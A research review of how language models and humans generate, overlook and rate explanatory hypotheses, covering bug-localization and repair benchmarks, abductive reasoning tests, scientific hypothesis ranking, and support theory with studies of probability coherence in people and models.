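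Chance plays a large part in these results. In *Loc2Repair*, Al Awad and Ivanov (2026) gave three other models the correct files, and the share of solved tasks rose from 44.7% to 52.4%. The models solved 230 tasks only with the hint and 114 only without it. Files suggested by two small models raised the share to about 49%, even though the suggestions were often wrong. Neither experiment tested naming only the type of fault or deliberately supplying a wrong file.

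### Supplying the wrong location

No published experiment appears to have compared prompts that name the correct cause, a plausible wrong cause or no cause, using bugs whose cause a model had initially omitted. A few studies include parts of this design.

Shi and colleagues studied wrong hints by using the mistakes that automated bug-locating tools make. They tested 18 combinations of tool, model and task set. On bugs where the tool's suggestions included no correct location, the hint lowered the success rate in 16 combinations, raised it in one and left it unchanged in one. The largest fall was from 60.4% to 48.1%. Agents usually started with the suggested files. When every suggested file was wrong, between 35% and 96% of the agents that had started there later opened a correct one. They could read the code and see that the suggestion didn't fit, which is harder for a model that has to rate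 a diagnosis from a fixed description.

Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, studied 177 incorrect programs written by models, for which tests could locate a suspicious passage. A model that rewrote this passage succeeded 4.3% of the time, compared with 1.1% when it rewrote a random passage of the same length as a placebo. Writing a new program without seeing the old one succeeded 10.1% of the time. The advantage of the suspicious passage over the random one was not statistically reliable in any single model.

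Jha's models had to fill a short gap in a program, and almost half the time they put back exactly the same code, so the low success rate is weak evidence of how useful a location would be to an agent. The fresh attempts are more instructive, because a model that solves a problem after somebody names the cause might also have solved it on a second try with no help. As far as Jha could verify, earlier hint experiments had not controlled for either a random location or a fresh attempt.

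The main experiment in *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers 120 real bugs in large distributed systems. GPT-6 Astra did best, with diagnoses that covered 86.1% of the faulty files but 72.6% of the faulty blocks of code. Jiang and colleagues blame "tunnel vision", in which an agent commits early to a plausible local explanation and rarely recovers if it started in the wrong place. They also ran a small trial on six bugs, giving a repair agent a good diagnosis, a bad one or none. The agent edited the faulty block in 50.0% of attempts with a good diagnosis, 11.1% with none and 0% with a bad one. Six bugs are very few, and an agent that follows a bad diagnosis will edit the wrong block. The trial shows that agents act on the diagnoses they receive, but doesn't measure how well they judge them.

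A better test could borrow a method from *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which freezes an agent just before a decision and studies what it does next. Researchers could freeze the checkout investigation after the agent had listed its three hypotheses, then continue it in three copies. They would suggest checking the order database in the first copy, suggest checking a login service that is not at fault in the second, and only ask the agent to keep looking in the third. If the agent recognises the right cause, it should find the backup much more often in the first copy than in the third, and it should soon drop the login service in the second.

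### A working fix as a check

Naming a cause can raise the model's rating of it whether or not it is correct, so a test that doesn't depend on those ratings is useful. The agent can pause the backup and time the checkout page. If the delay disappears, then returns when the backup resumes, the backup is very probably responsible. Restarting the login service, the foil, would leave the page as slow as before.

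A fix that works is weaker evidence that a diagnosis is right than one that makes the fault disappear and return on demand. In *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark of system failures, agents restored the system after 68% to 89% of correct diagnoses, but also after 22% to 62% of wrong ones. If an agent's figures were 80% and 40%, a successful repair would only double the odds that its diagnosis was right. Some agents that fixed the system after a wrong diagnosis had matched a familiar symptom to a familiar remedy without understanding the cause, while others had corrected their diagnosis along the way.

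An agent's own tests are a poor safeguard against missed root causes, since it writes them with the same hypothesis it used for the fix. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examines 12 programming tasks that have simple fixes but that no agent solved. The best agents found the correct file in all 12, but in 10 they patched the symptom or misjudged how far the fix should reach. One bug doubled the resolution of a saved figure on reload. The agent changed four files that display figures, but the correct fix was three lines in the code that saves them. The agents' fixes passed the tests they had written themselves but failed the benchmark's tests.

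Tests written by other people can miss a wrong cause too. Of the 488 faulty programs that Jha started with, 212 passed every test visible to the model. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, reviewed 812 repairs by hand and judged 72.7% poorly grounded in the evidence, including some that passed all the available tests. Mistakes in locating the cause accounted for 45.9% of these.

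A working fix can show that a diagnosis was right even if a grader would reject it for naming the wrong place. When Shi and colleagues compared successful repairs of the same bug, about one comparison in ten involved different files. Jiang and colleagues reviewed 20 diagnoses that had scored zero for location and found that four had explained the failure correctly but proposed a different place to intervene, so those four should not be counted as omissions.

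## Scientific hypotheses and other open explanation tasks

Research hypotheses and everyday explanations are harder to grade than proposed fixes or diagnoses. Engineers can test a fix, and doctors can often confirm a diagnosis eventually, but several hypotheses or explanations may fit the same evidence, and nobody may yet know which is true.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote abduction as a short argument: a surprising fact C is observed; if A were true, C would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect A. Because A already appears in the second step, somebody must think of A before the argument can start. Peirce described abduction sometimes as forming a hypothesis and sometimes as choosing one, according to the survey by Salimi and colleagues. In 1965, Gilbert Harman emphasized choosing with his "inference to the best explanation". Peter Lipton later combined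 the two, with a reasoner first producing a limited set of candidates and then selecting the best.

### Choosing an explanation and writing one

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison of the two stages, testing eight language models on 27 datasets, with 50 problems from each. Two of the datasets, ART and e-CARE, have both a selection and a generation version. An ART problem gives the beginning and end of a very short story and asks what happened in between. In one, the narrator's wife has a public holiday, and the couple later spend a relaxing evening on the couch. The selection version offers two explanations: they spent the day cycling at the lake, or they had no time to do anything.

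With two options, random guessing scores 50%. The table applies the same correction for guessing as for the medical exam questions, so the corrected score here is twice the accuracy, minus one.

| Dataset | Selection | Selection, corrected for guessing | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ART** | 84.5% | 69.0% | 38.2% |
| **e-CARE** | 82.8% | 65.6% | 47.5% |

The correction cuts the gap from 46 points to 31 on ART and from 35 to 18 on e-CARE. Grading probably accounts for much of the remaining gap. A program checks which option the model chose in the selection version, while in the generation version another language model decides whether the answer matches one reference explanation. The answer "we spent the day moving furniture" would have explained the evening on the couch, but it would not have matched the cycling trip in the reference.

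The earlier survey by Salimi and colleagues graded ART answers differently and reported results much higher than 38%. Of GPT-5.4's explanations, 94.0% met the requirements of the task, and a judge preferred them to the human-written reference in 71.3% of comparisons. GPT-5.4 was not among the eight models in AbductionBench, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, recent models seem unlikely to fail to explain most of these stories.

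Another problem with the e-CARE comparison is that a model can fail the generation task without overlooking any cause. In the dataset's published form, that task provides both cause and effect, and the model must explain why one leads to the other, whereas in the selection task it must choose the cause of an event.

Neither pair of averages shows whether models recognised the explanations they had failed to write. If the same stories appear in both versions, the existing data may be enough to find out. One could take the stories for which a model wrote a poor explanation, judged on its merits, and count how often it chose the right option over the other one.

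Asking models to reason in writing first did not reliably improve their hypotheses. It helped a lot when the explanation followed from combining premises in the prompt. On the logic dataset NeuLR, for example, Qwen 3.5 4B's score rose from 13.3% to 68.0%. But on a dataset about mechanisms in battery and materials research, GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 76.7% to 64.7%. More reasoning seems to help a model work out what its evidence implies, but to help much less when the missing idea has to come from outside that evidence.

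### The right hypothesis in the written reasoning

Salimi and colleagues also looked at whether three of the models considered the correct hypothesis while reasoning. A judge model divided each written trace into steps and marked those that raised the correct answer, weighed it, or argued for or against it. The average share of such steps was 0.36 in traces that ended with the correct answer and 0.16 in traces that ended with a wrong one.

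The figures of 36% for successful traces and 16% for failed ones are the shares of steps in which the models considered the right hypothesis, not the shares of traces. A ten-step trace that raises the right answer once and rejects it scores 0.1, and a trace that never mentions it scores 0.

Salimi and colleagues point out that the difference also partly reflects which answers were correct. A trace that reaches the right answer will nearly always mention it at least once, usually near the end. Length widens the gap too, because longer traces tended to be wrong more often and a single mention is a smaller share of a longer trace, such as an eighth of eight steps compared with a third of three. Some tasks also supplied answer options, so the correct hypothesis was in the prompt whether or not the model discussed it.

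Successful and failed traces differ less on measures that do not depend on knowing the right answer. Successful traces used 72% of the available observations on average, and failed ones used 61%. Failed traces were more likely to contain genuinely different hypotheses (0.70 against 0.59), which is some evidence against the idea that models fail simply because they consider too few possibilities. However, hard problems may also lead models to try more varied hypotheses.

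To study omissions, one would want a much simpler number, the share of failed traces on generation tasks in which the correct hypothesis appears at all. The failures where it appears could then be separated from those where it doesn't. Both can end in the same wrong answer. In one murder puzzle, a customer called Justin Tanner enters a shop's fitting rooms after the last sighting of the victim alive, and leaves shortly before a salesman finds the body. GPT-5.6 Luna's trace called Tanner a likely suspect, but its answer was Ed Puckett, who had left the fitting rooms before that last sighting. The answer alone would suggest that the model had overlooked Tanner. (A written trace need not reflect how a model actually reached its answer, so a hypothesis missing from the trace could still have played a part.)

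### First guesses that rarely change

In one AbductionBench dataset, adapted from AthenaBench, the model has to name the group behind a series of cyberattacks. It receives 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns and names one group after each turn. In 78.5% of 400 episodes, the model named the same group every time.

Sticking with a first answer was usually a mistake, because most first answers were wrong. The final scores and the number of changes imply that 326 of the 400 episodes began with a wrong answer. Only 7 of those ended with the right one, and 2 other episodes went from right to wrong. Changing answers more often didn't help by itself. Qwen 3.5 2B changed its answer in 48% of episodes and never named the right group.

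Salimi and colleagues conclude that models anchor on the explanation they formed from the first evidence. Anchoring would explain the result, but so would a lack of knowledge, since a model that has learned little about a group will not name it however much evidence it receives. The models were also shown their own earlier answers at every turn, which makes repetition more likely. A tester could separate these possibilities by giving a model all the evidence at once in a new conversation. If it then named the right group, its earlier answers had been preventing it from doing so. If it didn't, the tester could name the right group alongside an incorrect alternative.

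### Finding, composing and ranking research ideas

A new scientific hypothesis usually combines a problem with an idea from elsewhere. For example, backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, combines multi-layer networks with the chain rule from calculus. *ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds on this view by dividing discovery into finding the outside ideas ("inspirations"), composing a hypothesis from them, and ranking the resulting hypotheses. It draws on 1,386 papers in 12 disciplines, all published in 2024 or later so that models were less likely to have seen them in training.

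In the first step, a model received the research question and the titles and abstracts of 75 papers, two or three of which had inspired the published hypothesis. The model narrowed the 75 to 15, then to 3. In the second step, it received the papers that had inspired the hypothesis, and a judge scored how many of the hypothesis's key points it reproduced. In the third, it compared the published hypothesis with 15 rivals, one at a time and in both orders. DeepSeek-V3 did all three steps.

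| Step | Measure | DeepSeek-V3 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finding, first cut** | Real inspirations still among the 15 papers | 80.7% | 20% |
| **Finding, second cut** | Real inspirations still among the 3 papers | 44.8% | 4% |
| **Composing** | Score for key points, with real inspirations supplied | 53.8% | — |
| **Ranking** | Comparisons in which the published hypothesis won | 81.0% | 50% |

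These percentages measure different things, so multiplying them would be meaningless. But DeepSeek-V3 mostly loses the right idea before it has any hypothesis to rank. The second cut drops nearly half of the inspirations kept by the first. Many hypotheses need two inspirations, and if the model kept each one independently, it would keep both in only about 20% of cases (0.448²). The best results from any model were not much higher, at 45.7% for the second cut and 57.5% for composition.

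Models can also leave out ideas when they compose a hypothesis, which is more surprising because those ideas were in the prompt. Liu and colleagues examined 100 poor hypotheses and found that 52 omitted an important element of the background or the inspirations.

The first step also doesn't fully test finding, since a model picks from 75 papers and never has to think of one itself. GPT-4o strongly favoured papers closely related to the research question. At the first cut, it kept 55% of the wrong papers that were closely related, but only 2% of those from unrelated disciplines. This preference is usually sensible, but it becomes a problem when the useful idea comes from another field. Of 100 sampled retrieval errors, 23 involved a helpful paper from another discipline that used different terms.

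Weaker models also often failed to pick the right hypothesis at the ranking step. Most scored close to 50% or below, largely because their choices depended on the order of the two hypotheses. Llama 3.1 8B gave contradictory answers to 91.7% of pairs when the order changed. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may have a different weakness.

### Picking the real hypothesis out of sixteen

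In *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026) tested whether models can recognise the published hypothesis among other candidates, using 1,323 papers from ResearchBench. GPT-5 received each paper's background and research question with 16 candidate hypotheses, including the published one, and ranked the five most plausible. It ranked the published hypothesis first for 16.6% of papers, compared with 6.25% expected by chance, and in its top five for 41.7%, compared with 31.25%.

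GPT-5's second to fifth choices were barely better than random. They contained the published hypothesis for 25.1% of papers, compared with about 22% if those four places had been filled at random. Qwen 3 32B's second and third guesses about software failures had the same weakness.

This is good evidence that naming the right answer does not guarantee it a high rating, but weaker evidence that GPT-5 could not tell good hypotheses from bad ones. Of the 15 rivals, 10 were built from the research question and some of the real inspirations, so many were partly right. Choosing among them is much harder than choosing between scurvy and Cushing's syndrome. GPT-5 was also asked which hypotheses were most plausible and well supported, and a bold hypothesis that turned out well may have looked less plausible beforehand than a cautious rival.

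How the question is asked also seems to matter a lot. Rajwal and colleagues report that GPT-5 ranked the published hypothesis above a given rival only 37.4% of the time, which is below the 50% expected by chance, but their calculation put the published hypothesis last whenever it was outside the top five. Placing it at random among the other 11 positions in those cases gives about 57%. When Liu and colleagues showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, two hypotheses at a time, it chose the published one in 81.6% of comparisons. The two results come from different models, so the format may not explain the whole difference, but asking a model to rank a long list seems to be a poor way to test what it can recognise.

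Rajwal and colleagues also scored hypotheses without asking a model to judge them. They placed each candidate after the background and research question and measured how predictable its text was to seven smaller models. The score is the logarithm of the conditional perplexity that Hirosawa and colleagues used for diagnoses, and the candidate with the lowest score ranks first. A second version used the raw score *z* that the network gives each token before converting scores into probabilities. Across both versions and all seven models, the published hypothesis came first for 33.0% of papers, twice GPT-5's rate.

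The best single result was 53.1%, from Llama 3.2 1B with raw scores. Rajwal and colleagues picked it out as the highest of 14 combinations of model and scoring method after seeing all the results, and nobody had a reason to choose that combination in advance. Random error is a smaller concern, because with 1,323 papers the figure is accurate to within about three points. Raw scores gave only 13.5% with Gemma 2 2B and averaged 32.8% over all seven models, so someone applying the approach to a new set of hypotheses should expect a result closer to a third than a half.

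Even the 33.0% may partly reflect writing style. The published hypotheses come from scientists' papers, while language models wrote the rivals, and more fluent text is easier to predict. The background summary comes from the same paper as the published hypothesis, so the two may also share some phrasing. As with diagnoses, scoring each candidate after an unrelated background would show how much of the advantage comes from the text alone. Memorisation is a less likely explanation, because the training data for Llama 3.2 1B ends in December 2023, before any of these papers appeared.

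GPT-5 only ranked candidates from a prompt, and the seven smaller models only supplied probabilities. Because no model was tested both ways, these results cannot establish that models hold knowledge in their probabilities that they fail to express when asked.

### Problems with many valid answers

Suppose a machine turns 1 into 1, 10 into 1 and 100 into 1. It might reverse the digits, divide each number by itself, or always return 1. This example comes from He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GEAR*, who argue that a good abductive reasoner should find several such hypotheses. They score a set of hypotheses in three ways:

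- **Consistency:** whether each hypothesis reproduces the observations.
- **Generalizability:** how many new inputs it makes a prediction for.
- **Diversity:** how much the hypotheses disagree about those inputs.

One measure of diversity is the average number of different predictions per input. For the inputs 12, 20 and 100, reversing the digits gives 21, 2 and 1, while the other two rules always give 1. The three hypotheses therefore make two different predictions for 12, two for 20 and one for 100, an average of 5/3, even though all three are worded differently.

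He and colleagues gave nine models 1,500 small puzzles of this kind and kept asking for new hypotheses until a model had produced three bad ones. Of 50,340 hypotheses, 17,835 (35%) fitted the observations. Larger models did not reliably produce more diverse hypotheses. Llama 3.3 70B's, for example, disagreed with one another less than those of some models a tenth of its size.

Some problems are small enough for researchers to list every valid answer. For example, if disturbing gene A changes genes B and C, five causal diagrams without loops fit the result. A may act on each gene separately (one diagram), act on one gene that then acts on the other (two), or act on both directly while one also acts on the other (two). *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses such lists to calculate *validity*, the share of a model's answers that are valid, and *recovery*, the share of all valid answers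 that the model finds. A model that gives the same valid diagram five times has a validity of 100% and a recovery of 20%.

In the tests, the hypotheses that models proposed were often still valid when there were more valid hypotheses to find, but the models found a smaller share of them. The same happened with real genetic data that more than 100 hypotheses fitted. A model can therefore propose only valid hypotheses and still omit most of the possible explanations.

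Chen and colleagues show why more samples may not help. If a model gives hypothesis *h* a probability of *p*(*h*) in each of *N* independent samples, it produces *h* at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*(*h*))ᴺ. When a few favourites, *K* in number, share a probability of *α*, the expected number of different valid hypotheses is at most

*K* + *N*(1 − *α*).

If a model puts 99% of its probability on five of 100 valid hypotheses, 100 samples should yield no more than six different hypotheses. They will almost certainly miss a hypothesis with a probability of one in a million, just as they will miss one with a probability of zero, although more sampling could eventually find the first.

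### When the reference is one good answer among many

Most benchmarks compare a model's answer with a single reference answer. He et al. estimate that this method marks about 80% of equally plausible hypotheses wrong in their puzzles. Many of those hypotheses fail on further examples, but the model had not seen those examples, much as a doctor may not yet have seen the laboratory results.

Testing against a single reference explanation can record an omission when there is nothing wrong with the model's list. Suppose 20 hypotheses fit the evidence equally well and a model lists five of them. The reference would be missing from the list 75% of the time, and a tester would record an omission each time. If the tester then named the reference, the model would rate it highly, because it does fit the evidence. The result would look just like the scurvy case, even though the model had made no mistake.

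To expose this, the tester also needs to name a hypothesis that fits the evidence but is neither the reference nor on the model's list. An ordinary foil would not work, since a wrong hypothesis that fits poorly should get a low rating. If the model rates the well-fitting alternative as highly as the reference, it has no particular reason to prefer the reference, and leaving the reference off a list of five was reasonable.

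## Why mentioning a possibility raises its judged probability

People tend to think a possibility more likely simply because a question mentions it, even if nobody has recommended it. This differs from deferring to a doctor who says she suspects scurvy. A hypothesis can also deserve a high rating because it fits the evidence. Psychologists have studied the effect of mere mention for decades, but the evidence on language models is recent and rather mixed.

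### Support theory

In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description *A* has a support *s*(*A*), which is roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of *A* rather than *B* is

*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

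The theory's main assumption, the *unpacking principle*, is that listing the parts of a category generally raises its support. If this is right, people will judge "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" more probable than "death from an accident", although the two are the same event.

Suppose that for the bruised man, leukaemia has a support of 4, vasculitis 2, and the other three listed diagnoses 1 each, for a total of 9. If "something else" has a support of 1, its judged probability is 1/10, or 10%. If "something else" is then replaced with "scurvy, Cushing's syndrome or something else", with supports of 4, 1 and 1, the category's judged probability rises to 6/15, or 40%, and leukaemia's falls from 40% to 27%, with no new evidence about the patient. Cushing's syndrome, the foil, gets 7% by itself, compared with 10% for the whole category before.

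Rating one diagnosis at a time inflates the numbers further, because the alternative is then a vague "anything else". If that phrase always has a support of 5, scurvy gets 4/9 (44%) and Cushing's syndrome gets 1/6 (17%). Separate ratings of all seven named diagnoses would add up to 184%. Ratings of 80 for scurvy and 35 for leukaemia are therefore consistent with this theory, even though they total more than 100.

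### Physicians and unlisted diagnoses

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested the theory on doctors and medical students in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995). In the first experiment, 59 junior doctors at Stanford read about a 22-year-old actress with 12 hours of pain in the lower right of her abdomen, whose last period had been four weeks earlier. Half divided 100% probability among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same choices plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

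"None of the above" received a probability of 50% on the short list. The long list divided the same possibilities into three named diagnoses and a smaller "none of the above", which together received 69%. The probability of gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%.

These averages leave about 19% for ectopic pregnancy on the short list and 15% on the long one, so gastroenteritis lost nearly half its probability and ectopic pregnancy about a fifth. If the old possibilities had shrunk in proportion, as Karni and Vierø's rule requires, the long list would have had 19% for gastroenteritis and 12% for ectopic pregnancy. The groups were small and contained different doctors, but the result suggests that real judgments may not keep the ratios between old possibilities.

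Redelmeier and colleagues give two possible reasons for the rise. The longer list may have reminded doctors of diseases they had overlooked, or it may have drawn more attention to diseases they already had in mind. If it reminded them, the higher rating may be a correction, and the earlier omission looks like unawareness. If it only drew their attention, the rise is a suggestion effect and could happen just as easily with a wrong diagnosis.

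Redelmeier and colleagues designed the second experiment so that reminding physicians of a possibility could hardly affect their estimates. Fifty-two expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man admitted with a heart attack, and each estimated the probability of one outcome. The averages were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. These add up to 164% (95% confidence interval 134% to 194%). Physicians already know that a patient might live for five years, so the researchers attribute the excess over 100% to attention.

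To test whether people simply overestimate whatever they are asked about, the researchers gave the heart attack case to 149 medical students in Toronto and asked half of them about survival in hospital and half about death. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. General overestimation would have pushed the total above 100%. Support theory predicts a total near 100%, because with only two outcomes each question makes the other outcome obvious.

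A respondent might also reason that nobody would ask about an improbable diagnosis. Redelmeier and colleagues reply that such reasoning would have pushed the total for survival and death above 100%, that the heart attack experts knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, and that unpacking effects also occur when people know that the hypothesis was picked at random. The first reply is the weakest, because a respondent might take a question about scurvy as a sign that scurvy is likely, but would learn nothing about a patient's chances from being asked whether the patient will survive.

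Unpacking also affected a treatment decision. Another 148 students read about a woman with lupus, fever and a headache. When the text mentioned only sinusitis as an example of a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it also mentioned four more serious conditions, 32% did.

An effect the size of the one in the actress case would not explain the scurvy ratings. That effect, a rise from 50% to 69%, multiplies the odds by about 2.2. Scurvy's probability was at most one in six before anyone named it, and the same factor would raise that to 31%, far below 80%. This comparison is rough because the physicians' figures are for a whole category, and the effect on a single disease could be larger.

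### Cars that will not start

Engineers use fault trees, diagrams that divide a failure into categories of possible causes. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a tree for a car that will not start, with branches such as the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and one for "all other problems". Participants estimated how often each branch caused the failure. Other participants saw a tree with several major branches missing. They should have moved all of the missing branches' probability to "all other problems", but both they and experienced mechanics moved only a small part of it there and gave most of it to the branches they could still see.

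Fischhoff and colleagues gave people the list. In *Hypothesis Generation in an Automobile Malfunction Inference Task*, Tom Mehle (1982) studied the harder task of writing one. People who had to suggest causes for a car's faults left out many plausible ones and were too confident that their lists were complete. This is the closest human counterpart to a model that omits the right diagnosis and gives "something else" a small probability.

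### Noise in memory

A rival account needs no special principle about descriptions. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, suggest that people estimate a probability by counting remembered cases, and that they misread each memory with a small probability *d*. If an event's share of the memories is *P*, the average estimate will be

*P* + *d* − 2*dP*.

This pulls every estimate towards 50%. With *d* = 0.1, a true probability of 3% becomes an estimate of about 12%. The estimates for *n* exclusive parts add up to more than the estimate for the whole, by (*n* − 1)*d* on average, so the excess grows with the number of parts. For two complementary events, the errors cancel and the estimates add up to 1. Costello and Watts count this result as an advantage of their model, because Tversky and Koehler had to assume it separately. Their strongest evidence comes from sums in which the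 noise should cancel, such as *P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*) − *P*(*A* and *B*) − *P*(*A* or *B*). This sum is zero in probability theory, and its average across people's estimates in their experiments was very close to zero.

But noise in its simplest form doesn't fit the heart attack experiment well. For four outcomes that cover every possibility, the total should be 1 + 2*d*, so a total of 164% requires *d* = 0.32. With that much noise, no average estimate could be below 32%, but the average for death in hospital was 14%. An error rate low enough to produce that 14% would give a total of at most 128%, which is below the confidence interval. This isn't decisive, because there were only about 13 physicians per question.

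Noise also explains the scurvy ratings poorly. On average, it can raise a low probability towards 50% but not beyond it, and it would raise foils almost as much. With *d* = 0.1, a foil at 1% would rise to about 11%, while a diagnosis at 3% would rise to 12%.

### Sampling from too many hypotheses

Nobody can consider every possible explanation. In the account that Ishita Dasgupta, Eric Schulz and Samuel Gershman (2017) give in *Where Do Hypotheses Come From?*, the mind starts with one hypothesis and moves to related ones, tending to stay longer among those that explain the evidence well. It judges how probable a hypothesis is by how often it has come up. With unlimited time this would give the right probabilities, but people stop early, so the starting point still influences the answer.

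Mentioning scurvy gives the search a new starting point, which guarantees that scurvy comes up at least once and makes related causes, such as other vitamin deficiencies, more likely to come up. A hypothesis that the search never reaches gets no probability, however well it fits the evidence.

On this account, mentioning possibilities can also lower a judged probability. A short search that starts from unlikely examples may end before it reaches likelier ones. Steven Sloman, Yuval Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found this effect in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*. People judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less probable than death from "disease", because the examples are less typical causes of death than heart disease or cancer. The original version of support theory rules this out because it holds that unpacking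 never reduces support.

Testers can therefore distort a residual probability in either direction by including an example. Asking about "something else, such as scurvy" could make it too high, and asking about "something else, such as a snakebite" could make it too low.

### Do language models' probabilities add up?

Early results suggested that language models shared the human pattern. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. As in people, the sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms came out near zero and the others deviated from it, with smaller deviations in larger models.

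Zhu and Griffiths explain this with a Bayesian sampler, which combines a few mental samples with a prior centred on 50%. For *N* samples and a prior of strength *β*, its average estimate has the same form as Costello and Watts's, with *β*/(*N* + 2*β*) in place of *d*, so the averages cannot show which account is right. A model that answered 50% to everything would produce similar deviations.

Later tests produced more varied results. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, used 160 short texts, each with exactly three possible labels. For example, a medical abstract, shown without its conclusion, might support answering a research question with "yes", "no" or neither. They tested Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model. For Qwen, they recorded both the probability of "yes" as the next word and the probability it wrote when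 asked for one. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, asked small models acting as members of a simulated social network about a claim and then about its opposite. Every total in the table should be 100%.

| Who answered | Questions asked separately | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physicians** | Four outcomes | 164% | Redelmeier and colleagues |
| **Medical students** | Survival, death | 99% | Redelmeier and colleagues |
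| **Jev** | Three labels | 114% | Li and colleagues |
| **Jev** | A label, its negation | 105% | Li and colleagues |
| **Qwen3.8-27B, next word** | Three labels | 71% | Li and colleagues |
| **Qwen3.8-27B, next word** | A label, its negation | 74% | Li and colleagues |
| **Qwen3.8-27B, written** | Three labels | 103% | Li and colleagues |
| **Qwen3.8-27B, written** | A label, its negation | 105% | Li and colleagues |
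| **Qwen3-4B** | A claim, its opposite | 118% | Imel and Qi |

(The 103% follows from the average written probability for a single label, which was 0.9 points above one third.)

Only Jev comes close to the human pattern, with a small excess for two possibilities and a larger one for three. Qwen's totals depend more on how the researchers read the probability than on the number of possibilities. The written probability most resembles a named rating, and its excess for three labels is too small to distinguish from zero.

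Qwen3-4B's 118% seems to better fit an explanation that Redelmeier and colleagues rejected for people, which is that respondents overestimate whatever they are asked about. General sensitivity to wording doesn't explain the result, because changing a claim to its opposite shifted the three small models' answers two to ten times as much as paraphrasing it did. A model like this might give any diagnosis a higher rating when it is named, including a foil.

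*JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested 21 open models of the same kind as Jev and found that the hardest test was giving consistent probabilities to a statement and its negation. The two probabilities had to add up to within five points of 100%, and no model passed more than about a third of these tests. But a high coherence score means little by itself, because a dummy that ignored the text and spread its probability evenly scored higher on coherence than all 21 models.

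### Larger models and repeated answers

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared GPT-5 with 553 earlier human participants. GPT-5 answered 78 questions about the 2020 US election in the role of each participant. People's probabilities for a Biden win and a Trump win in the same state added up to a total that differed from 100% by 25 points on average, while GPT-5's totals were almost exactly 100%. The test was easier than it sounds because GPT-5 had access to its seven latest answers. These questions were the first six in each session, so its first answer in a pair was always available when it gave the second.

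Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, avoided this problem by asking every question in a separate conversation. Some items resemble diagnosis, with an inspection log for a faulty machine and three possible causes. Potash asked seven models for the probability of each cause and of a further event, both overall and assuming each cause in turn. If *z* stands for the causes and *X* for the event, the answers should satisfy

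*P*(*X*) = Σ *P*(*z*) *P*(*X* | *z*).

Across all item types, GPT-6.1 Sol missed this by 1.5 percentage points on average and Claude Opus 5.5 by 1.9. The separate probabilities for the possible causes nearly always added up to about 100% and never came near the physicians' 164%. This is good evidence that recent models do not automatically inflate the probability of each possibility they are asked about. But the log listed all three causes every time, whereas a doctor who asks a model about scurvy may not mention any alternatives.

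Noise explains only some of the remaining errors. Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate unstable answers from consistent contradictions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average error. GLM's error mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it, while much of Gemini's remained in every wording.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about future stock returns, one event at a time, and calculated how much a gambler could win for certain by betting against the answers. Every model was incoherent to some degree. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs for 95% of questions, so random variation could explain little of its incoherence. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt almost removed it. An irrelevant remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% made it worse.

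Not all the errors go in the direction that support theory predicts. In one example from Andrews and Sarkar, a model assigned two neighbouring ranges of returns probabilities of 40.0% and 38.3%, which add up to 3.4 points less than the 81.7% it assigned to the combined range.

Asking for several estimates in one answer is also an unreliable remedy. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, found that this helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Asking models to weight each estimate raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points.

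Testers who ask for words instead of numbers face a similar problem. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what percentages words such as "likely" and "unlikely" stand for. The averages for those two words added up to about 96%, compared with 85% for people.

### A direct test of unpacking

Totals above 100% are indirect evidence for unpacking. To test it directly, Li and colleagues described one event in two ways, using their three labels. "The label is not *X*" and "the label is either *Y* or *Z*" mean the same thing, but the second lists the parts, so support theory predicts it will get the higher probability.

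The list got a lower probability than the negation. Jev gave the list 62% on average and the negation 67%, while Qwen3.8-27B's next-word probabilities were about 43% and 50%. The size of the difference is uncertain, because Li and colleagues used only one wording for each description, and Qwen often put little next-word probability on either "yes" or "no" for the lists.

More importantly, every question began by defining all three labels, so the experiment could not test whether mentioning a possibility works as a reminder. It could test only whether repeating the parts drew more attention to them, and in these two models it did not. The reminding effect matters most for an omitted diagnosis, but its existence in models is still an assumption carried over from people.

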